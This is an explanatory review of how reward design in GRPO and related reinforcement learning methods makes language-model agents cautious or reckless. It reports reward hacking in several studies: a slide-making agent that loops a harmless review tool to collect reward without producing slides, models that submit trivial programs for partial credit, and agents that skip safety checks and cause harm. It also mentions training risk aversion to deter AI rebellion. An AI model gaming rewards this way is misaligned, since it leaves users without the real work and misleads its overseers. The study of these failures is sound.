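An optimistic agent does no better than others before its first success, because every return in its learned distribution is zero. After that success, optimism can lead it to try the chain again. If one attempt in 1,024 has succeeded, an agent that considers only the best 0.1% of outcomes values the chain at 1.95. It would give the same value to a lottery that pays 2 once in 1,024 tries, although practice improves the odds only in the chain.

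Novelty bonuses reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, even if the attempt fails. A typical bonus is 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has visited the situation. Suppose each wrong choice sends the agent back to the start. After 100 visits, the start brings a bonus of only 0.1, while the next new step in the chain brings 1, so the agent has a reason to go further. It needs only about two tries to find each new step. But if every wrong choice led somewhere different, the ten choices would have 1,024 possible endings, all equally new, and the bonus would not favour the right one. An agent may also waste time on something that always looks new, such as a screen showing random noise.

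Hindsight relabelling turns a failure into a success at another goal. Suppose a robot arm tries to push a block to one place and pushes it to another. The training program keeps the original record, with a score of zero, and adds a copy in which the second place was the goal and the attempt scored 1. An agent that receives its goal as an input can learn from both records, and may gradually learn to reach the place it originally missed. This works only if the failed attempt achieves something else useful. A misplaced block still reaches a position that could have been the goal, but a program that crashes rarely solves another problem.

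Relabelling can also make an agent too willing to take risks when results depend on luck. Suppose ten attempts at the risky action produce three wins and seven losses, and the program adds a copy of each attempt with its actual result as the goal. The three wins now appear twice under the goal of winning, and the copies of the losses go under the goal of losing. The records for winning therefore contain six successes in 13 attempts, or 46%, although the true chance is 30%. If a success is worth 1, this error is enough to make the agent prefer the risky action to a guaranteed 0.4.

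## Language models trained on pass-or-fail rewards

Many developers train language models on mathematics and programming with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model. GRPO is meant to raise the average reward, which is a risk-neutral goal. But its usual form divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With some kinds of reward, this division can train a model to avoid a risky action even when that action has the higher average reward.

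### How GRPO scores a group of attempts

The model writes several answers, say eight, to the same question, and a verifier scores each correct answer 1 and each wrong answer 0. The training program then calculates the advantages in three steps.

1. It averages the eight rewards. With two correct answers, the average is 0.25.
2. It subtracts the average from each reward, which leaves +0.75 for a correct answer and −0.25 for a wrong one.
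3. It divides by the standard deviation of the eight rewards, here 0.43, which gives +1.73 and −0.58.

The program then updates the model in proportion to these advantages. Most versions limit how much a single update can change the model's probabilities, and many penalize drifting from a reference model.

A wrong answer in this group has a reward of zero but an advantage of −0.58, so the model still learns from it. Marking wrong answers −1 instead of 0 would leave all eight advantages the same, because an advantage is the reward's distance from the group mean, measured in standard deviations.

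### When all eight attempts fail

If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average of 0, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The standard deviation is also 0, so programs add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero. Scoring failures as −1 would not help, because each reward would still equal the average. Partial credit would help if some failures earned more than others. The model also learns nothing when all eight answers are correct, because their rewards are equal too.

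If each answer is right with probability p, the chance that all eight get the same mark is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. This is 6% when p is 30%, 66% when p is 5%, and 92% when p is 1%. *Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 35% of questions gave no signal in its training runs with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how much these lost groups matter by training a 9-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems for 200 steps, with four attempts per problem. In one logged run, every attempt was wrong in 55% of groups and every attempt was correct in 14%. The researchers replaced the group average with a fixed reference, so that a correct answer always had an advantage of +1 and a wrong one −1. When every attempt in a group fails, training then makes those answers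 less likely and other answers more likely. They prove that, on average, updates from such groups raise the chance that at least one attempt in a group succeeds.

| Attempts per problem | Accuracy with the group average | Accuracy with the fixed reference |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.4% | 73.8% |
| 8 | 81.7% | 85.8% |

The untrained model scored 25.5%, so with groups of four the standard method had hardly taught it anything. Doubling the group size removed most of the difference. Results with the fixed reference also varied widely between runs, from 64.6% to 90.1% with groups of four. (The paper calls its standard method DrGRPO, although it keeps the division that the original Dr. GRPO drops.)

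These lost groups can stop a model from improving on hard questions. The model does not choose its questions, so this is not a preference for easy ones, though it may look like one. When every attempt in a group fails, training also does not discourage the approach the model took. A failed attempt has a negative advantage only if another attempt in the group scored higher, for example by taking a safe action.

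### How the division can reverse a choice

Suppose a group of eight attempts contains seven safe ones, which score 0.4 each, and one risky one, which scores 2 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise.

| Result of the risky attempt | Group average | Difference from the average | Standard deviation | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.60 | +1.40 | 0.53 | +2.65 |
| Failure | 0.35 | −0.35 | 0.13 | −2.65 |

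The gain from a success is four times as large as the loss from a failure before the division, but the two are equal in size afterward. The average advantage of the risky attempt is then 0.3 × 2.65 − 0.7 × 2.65 = −1.06, so training makes the risky action less likely. Without the division, the average advantage is 0.3 × 1.40 − 0.7 × 0.35 = +0.175, so training makes the action more likely.

An attempt that differs from seven equal ones always has an advantage of plus or minus √7 (about 2.65), as with the single answer among seven abstentions. A success worth 200 would therefore have the same effect as a success worth 2, and partial credit of 0.3 for a failure would change nothing, since 0.3 is still below 0.4. The risky action is favored only if it beats the safe one more than half the time, regardless of how much it wins or loses by.

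This rule favours the safe action when the risky one rarely succeeds, and the risky one when it rarely fails. For example, a risky action that earns a reward of 0.5 nine times in ten and −10 otherwise has an average reward of −0.55. If one attempt took this action and seven took the safe one, the risky attempt would still have an average advantage of +2.12.

The effect is strongest when the risky action is rare. The next table shows how the average advantage of a risky attempt varies with the number of risky attempts in a group of eight. A success is again worth 2.

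| Risky attempts in the group | With the division | Without the division |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.06 | +0.175 |
| 2 | −0.36 | +0.15 |
| 4 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| 6 | 0.00 | +0.05 |

The average update across all possible groups of eight attempts favours the safe action however often the model currently takes the risky one, though only very weakly once the risky action is common. *SocialRL* (2026) proves that this distortion is inversely proportional to the group size, so very large groups recover the right direction. Rare actions need such groups. If the model takes the risky action 1% of the time, the average update begins to favour it only at roughly 400 attempts per group, about four of them risky.

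The reversal also requires graded rewards. If every attempt scores either 1 or 0, a correct answer never has a negative advantage and a wrong answer never has a positive one, so the approach with the higher chance of success always gains more on average. Graded rewards are common outside mathematics, such as when a program scores research ideas by running them. The calculation also assumes that chance affects each attempt independently and that nothing else, such as a drift penalty, affects the update.

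### What researchers have found about the division

The best-known criticism of dividing by the standard deviation concerns very easy and very hard questions, not risky actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that rewards hardly vary on these questions, so dividing by their small standard deviation can make the updates unstable. Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO in 2025, which drops the division and uses only the difference from the group average.

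*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, with pass-or-fail rewards and large groups, Dr. GRPO raises the average success rate p, while GRPO raises the average of 2 × arcsin √p. Under GRPO, an extra percentage point of success therefore counts about five times as much on a question the model solves 1% of the time as on one it solves half of the time. This bias gives extra weight to the hardest questions as well as the easiest, so it does not make a model avoid risk.

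Other papers describe how the division discards information about the size of a reward. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two attempts, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. In the running example, a risky attempt paired with a safe one would then have an average advantage of −0.4. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives an example from product recommendation, where the reward is the share of people who named the recommended item. If only one list in the group contains a named item, that list's advantage is the same whether one person out of 40 named the item or all of them did. The paper calls this a worst case, and a model in one of its experiments trained well despite the division.

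Bereket and Leskovec (2025) ran the closest published test with chance outcomes in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. They trained models to state the probability of an event, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Honest forecasts earn the highest average reward under this rule. In a simulation with 20 kinds of event, GRPO drove the forecasts to the most extreme values allowed, 1% and 99%. The average gap between forecast and actual frequency was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards. The pattern was the same when they trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to predict the results of gene-editing experiments, with a gap of 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it.

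Extreme forecasts are the riskier choice here. For an event with a 70% chance, a forecast of 99% has an average reward of −1.39 because it loses heavily when the event doesn't happen, while an honest forecast averages −0.61. But the extreme forecast scores higher 70% of the time, so the result fits the calculation above, in which the division favours whatever wins more often. The result doesn't show that the division also produces caution when the better action usually loses. Showing that would need a test with rare, large successes.

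Removing the division also has drawbacks. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that the division works as an adaptive step size. In *GDPO* (2026), researchers trained a small model to use software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. The model got the format right 76% of the time with the division but never learned it without, while accuracy was about the same (30.2% with the division and 29.3% without). *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) finds that removing the division helps when rewards are graded and noisy, and makes little difference when they are exact marks of 1 and 0.

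A compromise is to scale all groups by the same constant. *Plan-R1* (2025), a study of route planning for self-driving cars, points out that rewards between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the usual division by the standard deviation at least doubles every advantage. Dropping that division makes the updates small relative to the drift penalty. The constant restores their size and still lets a large success count for more than a small failure.

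### Risk-seeking and risk-averse training can both help

Training on pass-or-fail rewards often makes a model more reliable on a single attempt but narrows the range of problems it can solve when given many attempts. Researchers measure this range with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A question with a 5% success rate has a pass@32 of 81%, so rare successes strongly affect pass@k. In *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), training a Llama model with 8 billion parameters using GRPO raised its average score on six mathematics tests from 9.9% to 11.8% for one attempt but lowered it from 27.9% to 21.0% for 32 attempts.

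Their remedy is to make training risk-seeking. They apply exponential utility to the rewards of the model's answers to one question, and leave out the division by the standard deviation. The advantage of an answer is

(1/β) × (e^(β × reward) / group average of e^(β × reward) − 1),

where a higher β means more risk-seeking. With β = 2, a lone success among eight attempts has an advantage of +1.55, compared with +0.88 under the plain difference from the average. A lone failure among eight has an advantage of −0.42 instead of −0.88. The model therefore learns more from a rare success on a hard question and less from a rare failure on an easy one.

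Jiang and colleagues compared this method with GRPO on five models. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the average score rose from 27.7% with GRPO to 30.3% with this method for one attempt, and from 48.1% to 53.1% for 32 attempts. For the smallest model, only the score for 32 attempts improved, from 37.5% to 42.0%. With very many attempts, two of the five models, including Llama, still did no better with this method than before any training.

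*RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports gains from the opposite attitude to risk. The method groups questions into bundles of five and scores each bundle by the number of correct answers. It gives extra weight to bundles in the lowest fifth of scores and stops rewarding further improvement in the highest fifth. A model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 46.65% on six mathematics tests after this training, compared with 40.41% after GRPO and 39.97% after Dr. GRPO. Part of the gain comes from two competition tests with only 30 problems each, on which the model answered 33.3% correctly instead of 20.0%.

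Ren and colleagues also tested a risk-seeking version of their method, which gives extra weight to the highest-scoring bundles. It did better for the first 50 steps but then improved more slowly, and the model's answers became much less varied. On two easier tests, risk-averse training averaged 65.80% without bundles, slightly below GRPO's 66.55%, and 68.25% with bundles of five.

Both methods give hard questions more weight, even though one seeks risk and the other avoids it, because they measure risk differently. Jiang and colleagues measure it by the spread of rewards among answers to a single question, so seeking risk means valuing a rare success. Ren and colleagues measure it by the spread of scores among bundles of questions, so avoiding risk means focusing on the bundles with low scores, which usually contain hard questions.

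Neither method changes which answer is best, since attitudes to risk make no difference when an answer can only pass or fail. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gets a similar effect without referring to risk. Its method divides each reward's difference from the group average by the group's success rate instead of its standard deviation. With enough attempts, this maximizes the logarithm of the success rate, log p. The slope of log p equals the slope of pass@1, plus half the slope of pass@2, a third of the slope of pass@3 and so on, so training rewards the model for succeeding at least once in many attempts as well as on the first.

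The table below shows how much an extra percentage point of success counts at different success rates, relative to a question the model solves half the time. The figures assume large groups.

| Method | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from the average only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 5.0 | 1.7 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Jiang and colleagues, β = 2 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Tajwar and colleagues | 50 | 5 | 1 | 0.6 |

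Tajwar and colleagues first tested their method on image classification, where ordinary training can maximize log p exactly. A network trained on average reward made almost no progress even with 1,024 guesses per image, while their method came close to matching exact training. On reasoning tasks, their models needed up to 20 times fewer attempts than GRPO-trained models to reach the same pass@k. But the model still learns nothing from a question if every attempt in the group fails, so a weight of 50 helps little until the model makes enough attempts to succeed at least once.

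### Is lost variety a kind of caution?

Risk-seeking training can outperform ordinary training even when no action is riskier than another, so its success may not mean that ordinary training is risk-averse. Jiang and colleagues simulated a choice among 100 actions, each with a fixed reward. The best action had a reward of 1.0, and a separate group of actions peaked at 0.6. The policy started out concentrated on the lower peak. Ordinary training stayed there, while training with β of 4 or more moved to the best action.

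Jiang and colleagues prove that one step of ordinary training can make the best action less likely. Suppose a model chooses an action worth 0.6 in 90% of cases, one worth 0 in 9% and one worth 1 in 1%. The average reward is 0.55, so the actions worth 0.6 and 1 both have positive advantages. But the model takes the 0.6 action so much more often that its score rises ten times as much as the best action's, and the probability of the best action falls. With β = 4, that probability rises instead. The researchers also prove that a large enough β always raises it in a single step, but that increasing β beyond a certain point makes the improvement smaller. In their simulation, very high values also slowed learning.

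The model's habit of choosing the familiar action holds it back in this example. The risk-seeking objective responds to the spread in rewards that comes from the model varying its choices, and would do so even if every action had a guaranteed payoff. Better results from such training are therefore not evidence that the model was avoiding risky actions.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) traces the loss of variety in models' answers to pass-or-fail rewards. If a question has many correct answers, a model that always gives the same one earns the same average reward, 1, as a model that uses all of them. In theory, adding a small penalty for drifting from the original model makes the best policy one that drops the wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions. But a real model may be unable to represent that policy, and can easily repeat one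 correct answer instead.

Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, which pass if the first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences pass. The model chooses each symbol by looking only at the one before it, so it can't check the first symbol when choosing the third. With a weak drift penalty, it learned to repeat one symbol, and 97% of its sequences were 000, 111 or 222. When Dymetman weakened the penalty further, 97% were 000 alone.

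The first of these changes resembles caution. This model can't reliably produce sequences such as 010, so its attempts at them often fail. A risk-neutral agent would also avoid them, because their average reward is lower. Reliability doesn't explain the second change, because 111 and 222 also pass every time.

Some researchers therefore change the drift penalty but not the model's attitude to risk. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) uses a penalty for losing answers the model could originally give. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) trains the model directly towards its original distribution with the wrong answers removed, and lets the designer trade accuracy against variety. If such changes restore variety, the original narrowing cannot be attributed to risk aversion.

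### Agents that neglect rare harm

Some models trained with GRPO become too bold. Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, studied agents that carry out ordinary office and computing tasks with software tools. Acting at once usually works, but about one time in ten a hidden hazard turns the same action into serious harm. The agent can check first, at a small cost in reward. The researchers trained three models on two sets of such tasks, and measured how often each caused harm when the hazard was present. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

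| Training | Harm on SafeTask | Harm on CAPE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 31.2% |
| GRPO | 99.7% | 86.3% |
| TAP, their risk-averse method | 66.5% | 0.0% |

GRPO made all three models more harmful on both sets of tasks, mainly because acting at once scored higher on average than checking first, even after the penalties for harm. A risk-neutral agent should therefore skip the check. Whether skipping it is a mistake depends on how well the penalties reflect the true damage and how much users dislike rare disasters. Dong and colleagues assume that users are risk-averse.

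Larger penalties did not solve the problem. When the researchers multiplied all negative rewards on SafeTask by eight, Qwen3-8B still caused harm in 94.3% of cases, and the other two models slightly more often. They attribute this to the division by the standard deviation. If one attempt in a group of eight is harmful and the seven harmless ones earn equal rewards, the harmful attempt gets an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty is 4 or 40. They did not test larger penalties without the division, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the problem the division causes.

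TAP keeps the division and then applies exponential utility with a negative β, so the worst attempts dominate the update. The harmful attempt in a group of eight would have an advantage of about −6.9. The trained agents still completed most tasks and avoided harm mainly by checking first. But TAP would be the wrong choice for the running example. With one risky attempt among seven safe ones, it would lower the risky attempt's average advantage from −1.06 to about −4.5, even though the risky action has the higher average reward.

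### Do trained attitudes to risk spread?

A preference for safe actions would matter more if a model carried it from its training tasks into unrelated decisions. Evidence on whether this happens comes from researchers who want to make models cautious. They reason that an AI system with harmful goals would be less likely to rebel against its developers if it preferred a small, certain payment to a gamble on a very large one.

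In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to make risk-averse choices in low-stakes gambles, then tested it on gambles with astronomically high stakes. The model chose the safe option 2% of the time before training, about 70% after training on worked examples, and 52% after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Adjusting its internal activity directly, without further training, gave 39%. The risk aversion carried over to much larger stakes, but too inconsistently for the researchers to rely on it as a safeguard.

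Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried a more general approach in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. They wrote a description of a risk-averse character and trained four models to behave as if it were always in their instructions. The training used open-ended situations and left out the multiple-choice gambles of the later test, but the models still became more risk-averse on that test. In the two Gemma models, risk aversion also carried over strongly from money to computing time, and more weakly to decisions about saving lives. The two Qwen models learned the character much less well.

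As a side effect, the training made all four models prefer immediate rewards more strongly. It also made the largest Gemma model too cautious in close decisions, where it refused gambles that an agent with the intended degree of risk aversion would accept.

Both studies taught risk aversion directly, through examples or descriptions of risk-averse choices. A model that learns from its scores to avoid one unreliable method of solving a problem isn't taught to avoid risk in general, so these results don't show that its risk aversion would spread in the same way.

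*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found some risk aversion in every model tested except Qwen3-8B. Claude Opus 5 was considerably more risk-averse than other leading models. Most models' risk attitudes changed little between settings, though Opus 5 became more cautious in most of the written scenarios. But a finished model has gone through many kinds of training, and it is impossible to tell from its choices alone which kind made it cautious.

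## Agents trained on research and engineering tasks

In research and engineering tasks, one working program can score much higher than another, but many attempts fail outright. A program with a bug often produces nothing to score, and designers usually give it a zero. An agent can avoid these zeros by proposing small changes that almost always work.

### A model that proposed research ideas

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, Qwen3-30B, to propose research ideas and rewarded it according to how well each idea worked. The model read an existing program for training AI models and described a way to improve it. Another language model turned the idea into code, and a computing cluster ran the code. An idea scored 0 if its code failed.

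The researchers trained Qwen3-30B with standard GRPO in each of two environments. In the post-training environment, the existing program used GRPO to teach mathematics to a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the reward was that model's accuracy on a fixed set of problems. In the pre-training environment, the existing program trained a small language model from scratch for 25 minutes. The reward was 1 divided by the validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts new text.

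| | Post-training | Pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for an idea that runs | Accuracy | 1 / loss |
| Reward for an idea that fails | 0 | 0 |
| Ideas per group | 256 | 128 |
| Reward of the unmodified program | 0.480 | 0.307 |
| Average reward at the start | 0.253 | 0.194 |
| Average reward at the end | 0.343 (40 epochs) | 0.246 (68 epochs) |

The average reward rose in both environments, but the best reward in each epoch (one round of proposals) fluctuated without a clear trend. Si and colleagues care more about the best reward, because one breakthrough is worth more to a researcher than many ideas that are good on average.

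The ideas also became simpler. In the pre-training environment, 51 of the 128 ideas in the first epoch were versions of the same two: replacing one standard type of layer with another, and averaging the model's recent versions. By the last epoch, 119 of the 128 were. The model's reasoning became much shorter in both environments, while its descriptions of the ideas stayed about the same length. Over the first 20 epochs, the 30% of ideas with the longest reasoning ran successfully less often than the 30% with the shortest. Si and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning leads to more complex ideas, which fail more often, so training favours short reasoning. Alternatively, long reasoning may sometimes have used up the limit of 8,192 tokens (word fragments) before the model had stated its idea.

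### What a failed idea cost

Fewer failures could explain the whole rise in the average. If every idea that ran had only matched the unmodified program, a rise from 63% to 80% in the share of ideas that ran would have raised the average reward in the pre-training environment from 0.194 to 0.246. In the post-training environment, a rise in that share from 53% to 71% would have been enough to explain the increase. Si and colleagues describe the pre-training result as a fall in average loss from 5.150 to 4.066, but these figures are the reciprocals of averages that include the zeros given to failed ideas, so they don't show that the working ideas improved.

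Under the reward formulas, a failure lowered the reward by more than the best ideas raised it. In a separate part of the study, the best pre-training idea reached a loss of 3.14, for a reward of 0.318. A change that leaves the program as good as before has a reward of 0.307. An idea as good as the best one therefore has a higher average reward than such a change only if its code runs more than 96% of the time. In the post-training environment, where the best idea reached an accuracy of 69.4%, the code has to run more than 69% of the time.

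A researcher whose idea fails can go back to the old program, having lost only the time spent. If failed ideas received the old program's reward of 0.307, any idea with a chance of improving the program would be worth trying, as long as it did no harm when it ran. In this sense, a score of zero undervalues failed attempts and can reverse the ranking of two ideas. But a reward of 0.307 for failure would reward idleness. Deliberately broken code would earn as much as a harmless change, and more than a genuine attempt that ran and made the program worse. Genuine attempts often did make it worse. In the separate part of the study, GPT-5's ideas for new algorithms had an average loss of 3.894, compared with 3.255 for the unmodified program.

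### Other explanations

The zero score may not be the only cause, or even the main one. Si and colleagues point out that many promising ideas failed because the model that wrote the code could not implement them. Most of these failures involved complicated changes or software that the system didn't support. In the post-training environment, 84% of one set of ideas from Claude 4.5 Sonnet ran when Claude wrote the code, but only 42% ran when GPT-5 did. A model that was better at coding would have produced fewer zeros for complex ideas, so the two causes work together.

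Complex ideas may also have been worse on average, even when they ran. Si and colleagues compared new algorithms with simple changes of settings in an evolutionary search, where Claude 4.5 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 repeatedly built on earlier ideas. Changes of settings had the better average in five of six comparisons, but new algorithms produced the top result in four. This was partly because the models usually proposed many more algorithms, giving them more chances at the top result. Still, new algorithms fit the pattern of a risky action with a lower average, which a risk-neutral agent would avoid whatever the reward for failure.

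GRPO's division by the standard deviation is a less likely cause. It can reverse a choice when a group contains one risky attempt and a few nearly identical safe ones. Here the groups were large, and so many early ideas failed that one idea hardly changed the standard deviation. The division could have mattered more later, once most ideas were alike.

Ordinary loss of variety is harder to rule out. The two favourite ideas already made up 40% of the proposals in the first epoch, so they would have received more reinforcement than rare ideas of equal quality. They were also easy to implement, so the experiment can't show whether they spread because they were safe or because they were common.

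Si and colleagues tried three remedies in the post-training environment, all of which still scored failed attempts as zero. Showing the model earlier ideas and their results brought no significant improvement in the early epochs. A bonus for longer responses stopped the reasoning from shrinking but did not raise the total reward, which suggests that short reasoning was a symptom of the problem rather than its cause. A penalty for repeating earlier ideas kept the ideas varied, but the reward for their performance rose about as much as before. The researchers stopped these runs early.

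The evolutionary search did find better ideas. It ran them on the same system, but failures did little harm because it kept only ideas that had beaten the unmodified program and tried to improve those. However, it used stronger models than Qwen3-30B and did not train them further, so the way it treated failures may not explain the better results.

To test whether the zero reward causes the caution, researchers could train the same model several times with the same code-writing model, changing only the reward for failed ideas. Some runs would keep the zero, some would give failures a reward close to that of the unmodified program, and some would leave failed ideas out of the group. Programmers would then implement a sample of ideas from every run, including ideas whose code had failed. If the zero does cause the caution, the other runs should produce more complex ideas, and the best of these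 should beat the best ideas from the runs with the zero. Adding the same amount to every reward would not test this, because GRPO subtracts the group average.

### A slide-making agent that stopped making slides

An agent can also settle on a safe action when failures score below zero. In *Learning to Present*, Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model to make business presentations with 14 software tools. The reward for each step was the resulting change in the presentation's quality, plus 0.01 if the tool worked or minus 0.02 if it failed. Finishing successfully earned another 0.1. The training reward also included penalties of 1 for a failed tool call and 2 for output the system could not read.

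After 200 training steps, the agent completed 95.8% of its presentations, compared with 70.8% before training. After 300 steps, it completed none. It took two useful actions and then called the review_deck tool for the remaining 33 turns. After 1,000 steps, it called review_deck on all 35 turns. This tool reports on the presentation without changing it and never fails, so the agent collected 0.35 points without making any slides. The average training reward kept improving while the completion rate fell, from about −0.66 just before step 200 to around −0.1 after step 400.

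Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam name three causes. The training had no penalty for drifting from the original model, the bonus of 0.01 rewarded tools that carry no risk, and each group contained only two attempts. With groups this small, GRPO's advantages reflect which attempt scored higher but not by how much. The researchers did not vary these factors separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

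The bonus alone does not make the loop the best strategy. Under the step rewards, a presentation of the quality the agent reached at step 200 would earn about 1.04 points if it took 22 successful steps, three times as much as the loop. The penalty of 1 for a failed call could matter more. If a new slide adds 0.1 to the quality, attempting one earns more on average than a review only if the attempt works more than 91% of the time. With a penalty of 0.02, the threshold would be 23%.

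The small groups are a less convincing cause. When one of the two attempts is a review and the other tries to add a slide, the second gets the positive advantage if it succeeds and improves the presentation. Training should then favour adding slides if this happens more than half of the time, even though the penalty of 1 makes adding one worthwhile only above a 91% success rate. Small groups would favour reviewing only if the useful tools usually failed or made the presentation worse.

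The researchers evaluated the model from step 200. For future training, they recommend larger groups, a drift penalty, and either a penalty for using tools that only report information or a bonus that shrinks with repeated use.

### Partial credit for unfinished programs

Partial credit can help an agent that rarely produces a working program. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 12 data-science competitions. A program that failed before completing any stage scored −10, and each completed stage added 0.1. The stages were importing software, loading the data, building a model, training it and making predictions. A program that worked received its competition score, usually between −1 and 1.

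To detect the stages, a separate copy of the original model added lines to the program that printed a message after each stage. Yang and colleagues kept this copy fixed during training. If the agent had added the messages itself, it could have earned credit by printing them without doing the work.

Without partial credit, the agent could avoid a difficult stage. In a competition to find the words that express a tweet's sentiment, it learned to skip the training data and search each test tweet for a phrase using the competition's scoring formula. Partial credit made the average score rise faster, and runs without it were more likely never to produce a valid program. With the full method, the small model beat the larger models of the time, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 8 of the 12 tasks. The researchers chose tasks on which the untrained model could already produce at least one valid program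 in 128 attempts, so the results don't cover tasks where it never succeeds.

This scheme still punishes failure more than a zero would. A program that completes all five stages but fails to save its results scores −9.5. Suppose a safe program always scores 0.6, while an ambitious one scores 0.9 if it works and −9.5 if it fails at this last step. The ambitious program has the higher average only if it works more than 97% of the time. If failures scored zero, 67% would be enough. A weak agent can learn from the partial credit which failures were closer to success, but the credit does little to make occasional failure acceptable.

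Credit for failed attempts can also be too generous. In the *Agnostics* study (2025), a reward of 0.2 for programs that ran without errors but gave wrong answers taught models to submit trivial programs. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and an honest attempt is correct 10% of the time, runs with a wrong answer 50% of the time and crashes otherwise. Its average reward is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2, the same as for a trivial program that always runs. A model whose attempts are correct less often than this earns more by submitting trivial programs. Yang and colleagues avoided the problem by rewarding every partly successful program far less than any working one.

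### Programs that take longer to run

Ambitious programs often take longer to run, which can count against them even when they work. Yang and colleagues found this in training systems that run many programs at once and update the agent as results arrive. If an agent writes two programs equally often, and one takes a minute to run while the other takes ten, the fast program produces ten times as many results in the same period. Suppose the fast program has an advantage of +0.14 and the slow one +0.16. The fast program then contributes 1.4 to the agent's learning for every 0.16 from the slow one, even though the slow one is better. Slow programs are also more likely to reach the time limit and count as failures.

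In a competition to predict which requests for free pizza would succeed, this bias led the agent to a simple statistical model that ran in less than a second and scored 0.64. Yang and colleagues corrected the bias by multiplying each update by the program's running time, which restores the values of 0.14 and 0.16. The agent then found slower methods that scored better. The average running time of its programs still fell during training, so the correction did not remove every advantage of fast programs.

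This bias is about time and would exist even if no program ever failed. It can still look like risk aversion because it also drives out ambitious programs.

Sometimes a designer wants fast programs. Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, trained agents to maximize reward per unit of time. Their method deducts a charge for each second:

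adjusted reward = reward − rate × running time.

The rate is an estimate of how much reward the agent could earn per second by choosing well. If it is 0.01, a program that scores 0.70 in 13 seconds has an adjusted reward of 0.57, and one that scores 0.65 in 5 seconds has 0.60.

Under this rule, giving failures a reward of zero would be a serious mistake because it would teach the agent to fail quickly. When the rate is as high as the agent can achieve on a task, the best program's adjusted reward is zero and every less efficient program's is negative. A program that crashes immediately would get a reward of zero with almost no time penalty, so it would score nearly as well as the best program and better than all the others. Tian and Yang therefore count every failure as having used the full time limit and give it a reward of −10.

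On 22 data-science tasks, the method's average score was 19.2% better than that of ordinary training with the same 4-billion-parameter model and total running time, excluding the tasks with the largest and smallest improvements. In a task similar to the pre-training environment of Si and colleagues, the loss fell further below its target, by a margin 85.7% larger than with ordinary training.

An agent that writes a simple program isn't necessarily avoiding risk. In one example from Tian and Yang, ordinary training produced a program with 1,200 decision trees that took 13 seconds and had a prediction error of 0.727. Their method produced a simpler statistical model that took 5 seconds and had an error of 0.469.

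### Training for the best result

The average reward is the wrong goal if the designer will keep only the best attempt. Suppose a success in the running example is worth 1 and a failure is worth nothing. The safe action then has the higher average, 0.40 compared with 0.30 for the risky action. But the best of eight safe attempts is still worth 0.40, while the best of eight risky attempts is worth 0.94 on average, because at least one succeeds 94% of the time. Training on the average therefore teaches the agent to choose the safe action, even though every score is accurate.

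*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) presents TTT-Discover, a method that favours the best attempts. It trains a language model on a single problem, such as making a program run faster, and keeps the best solution it finds. The training uses exponential utility, which gives high rewards much more weight, and the strength of this weighting, β, adjusts automatically to the rewards. The method also saves earlier solutions and chooses promising ones to improve further.

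Invalid solutions also score zero here, but the score for failure matters much less under this training goal. With β = 5, raising that score from zero to 0.2 increases the risky action's value only from 0.76 to 0.77. Under the plain average, the same change increases it from 0.30 to 0.44, which is enough to reverse the choice.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the parts of their method on a program for graphics processors. The reward was inversely proportional to the program's running time, or zero if the program gave wrong results or took too long. They gave every version of the method the same number of attempts. The fastest human entry took 1,371 microseconds.

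| Training goal | Builds on earlier solutions | Fastest program (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Best result, adjustable β | Yes | 1,203 |
| Best result, fixed β | Yes | 1,484 |
| Average reward | Yes | 1,986 |
| No training | Yes | 2,061 |
| Best result, adjustable β | No | 5,274 |
| Average reward | No | 5,329 |
| No training | No | 5,352 |

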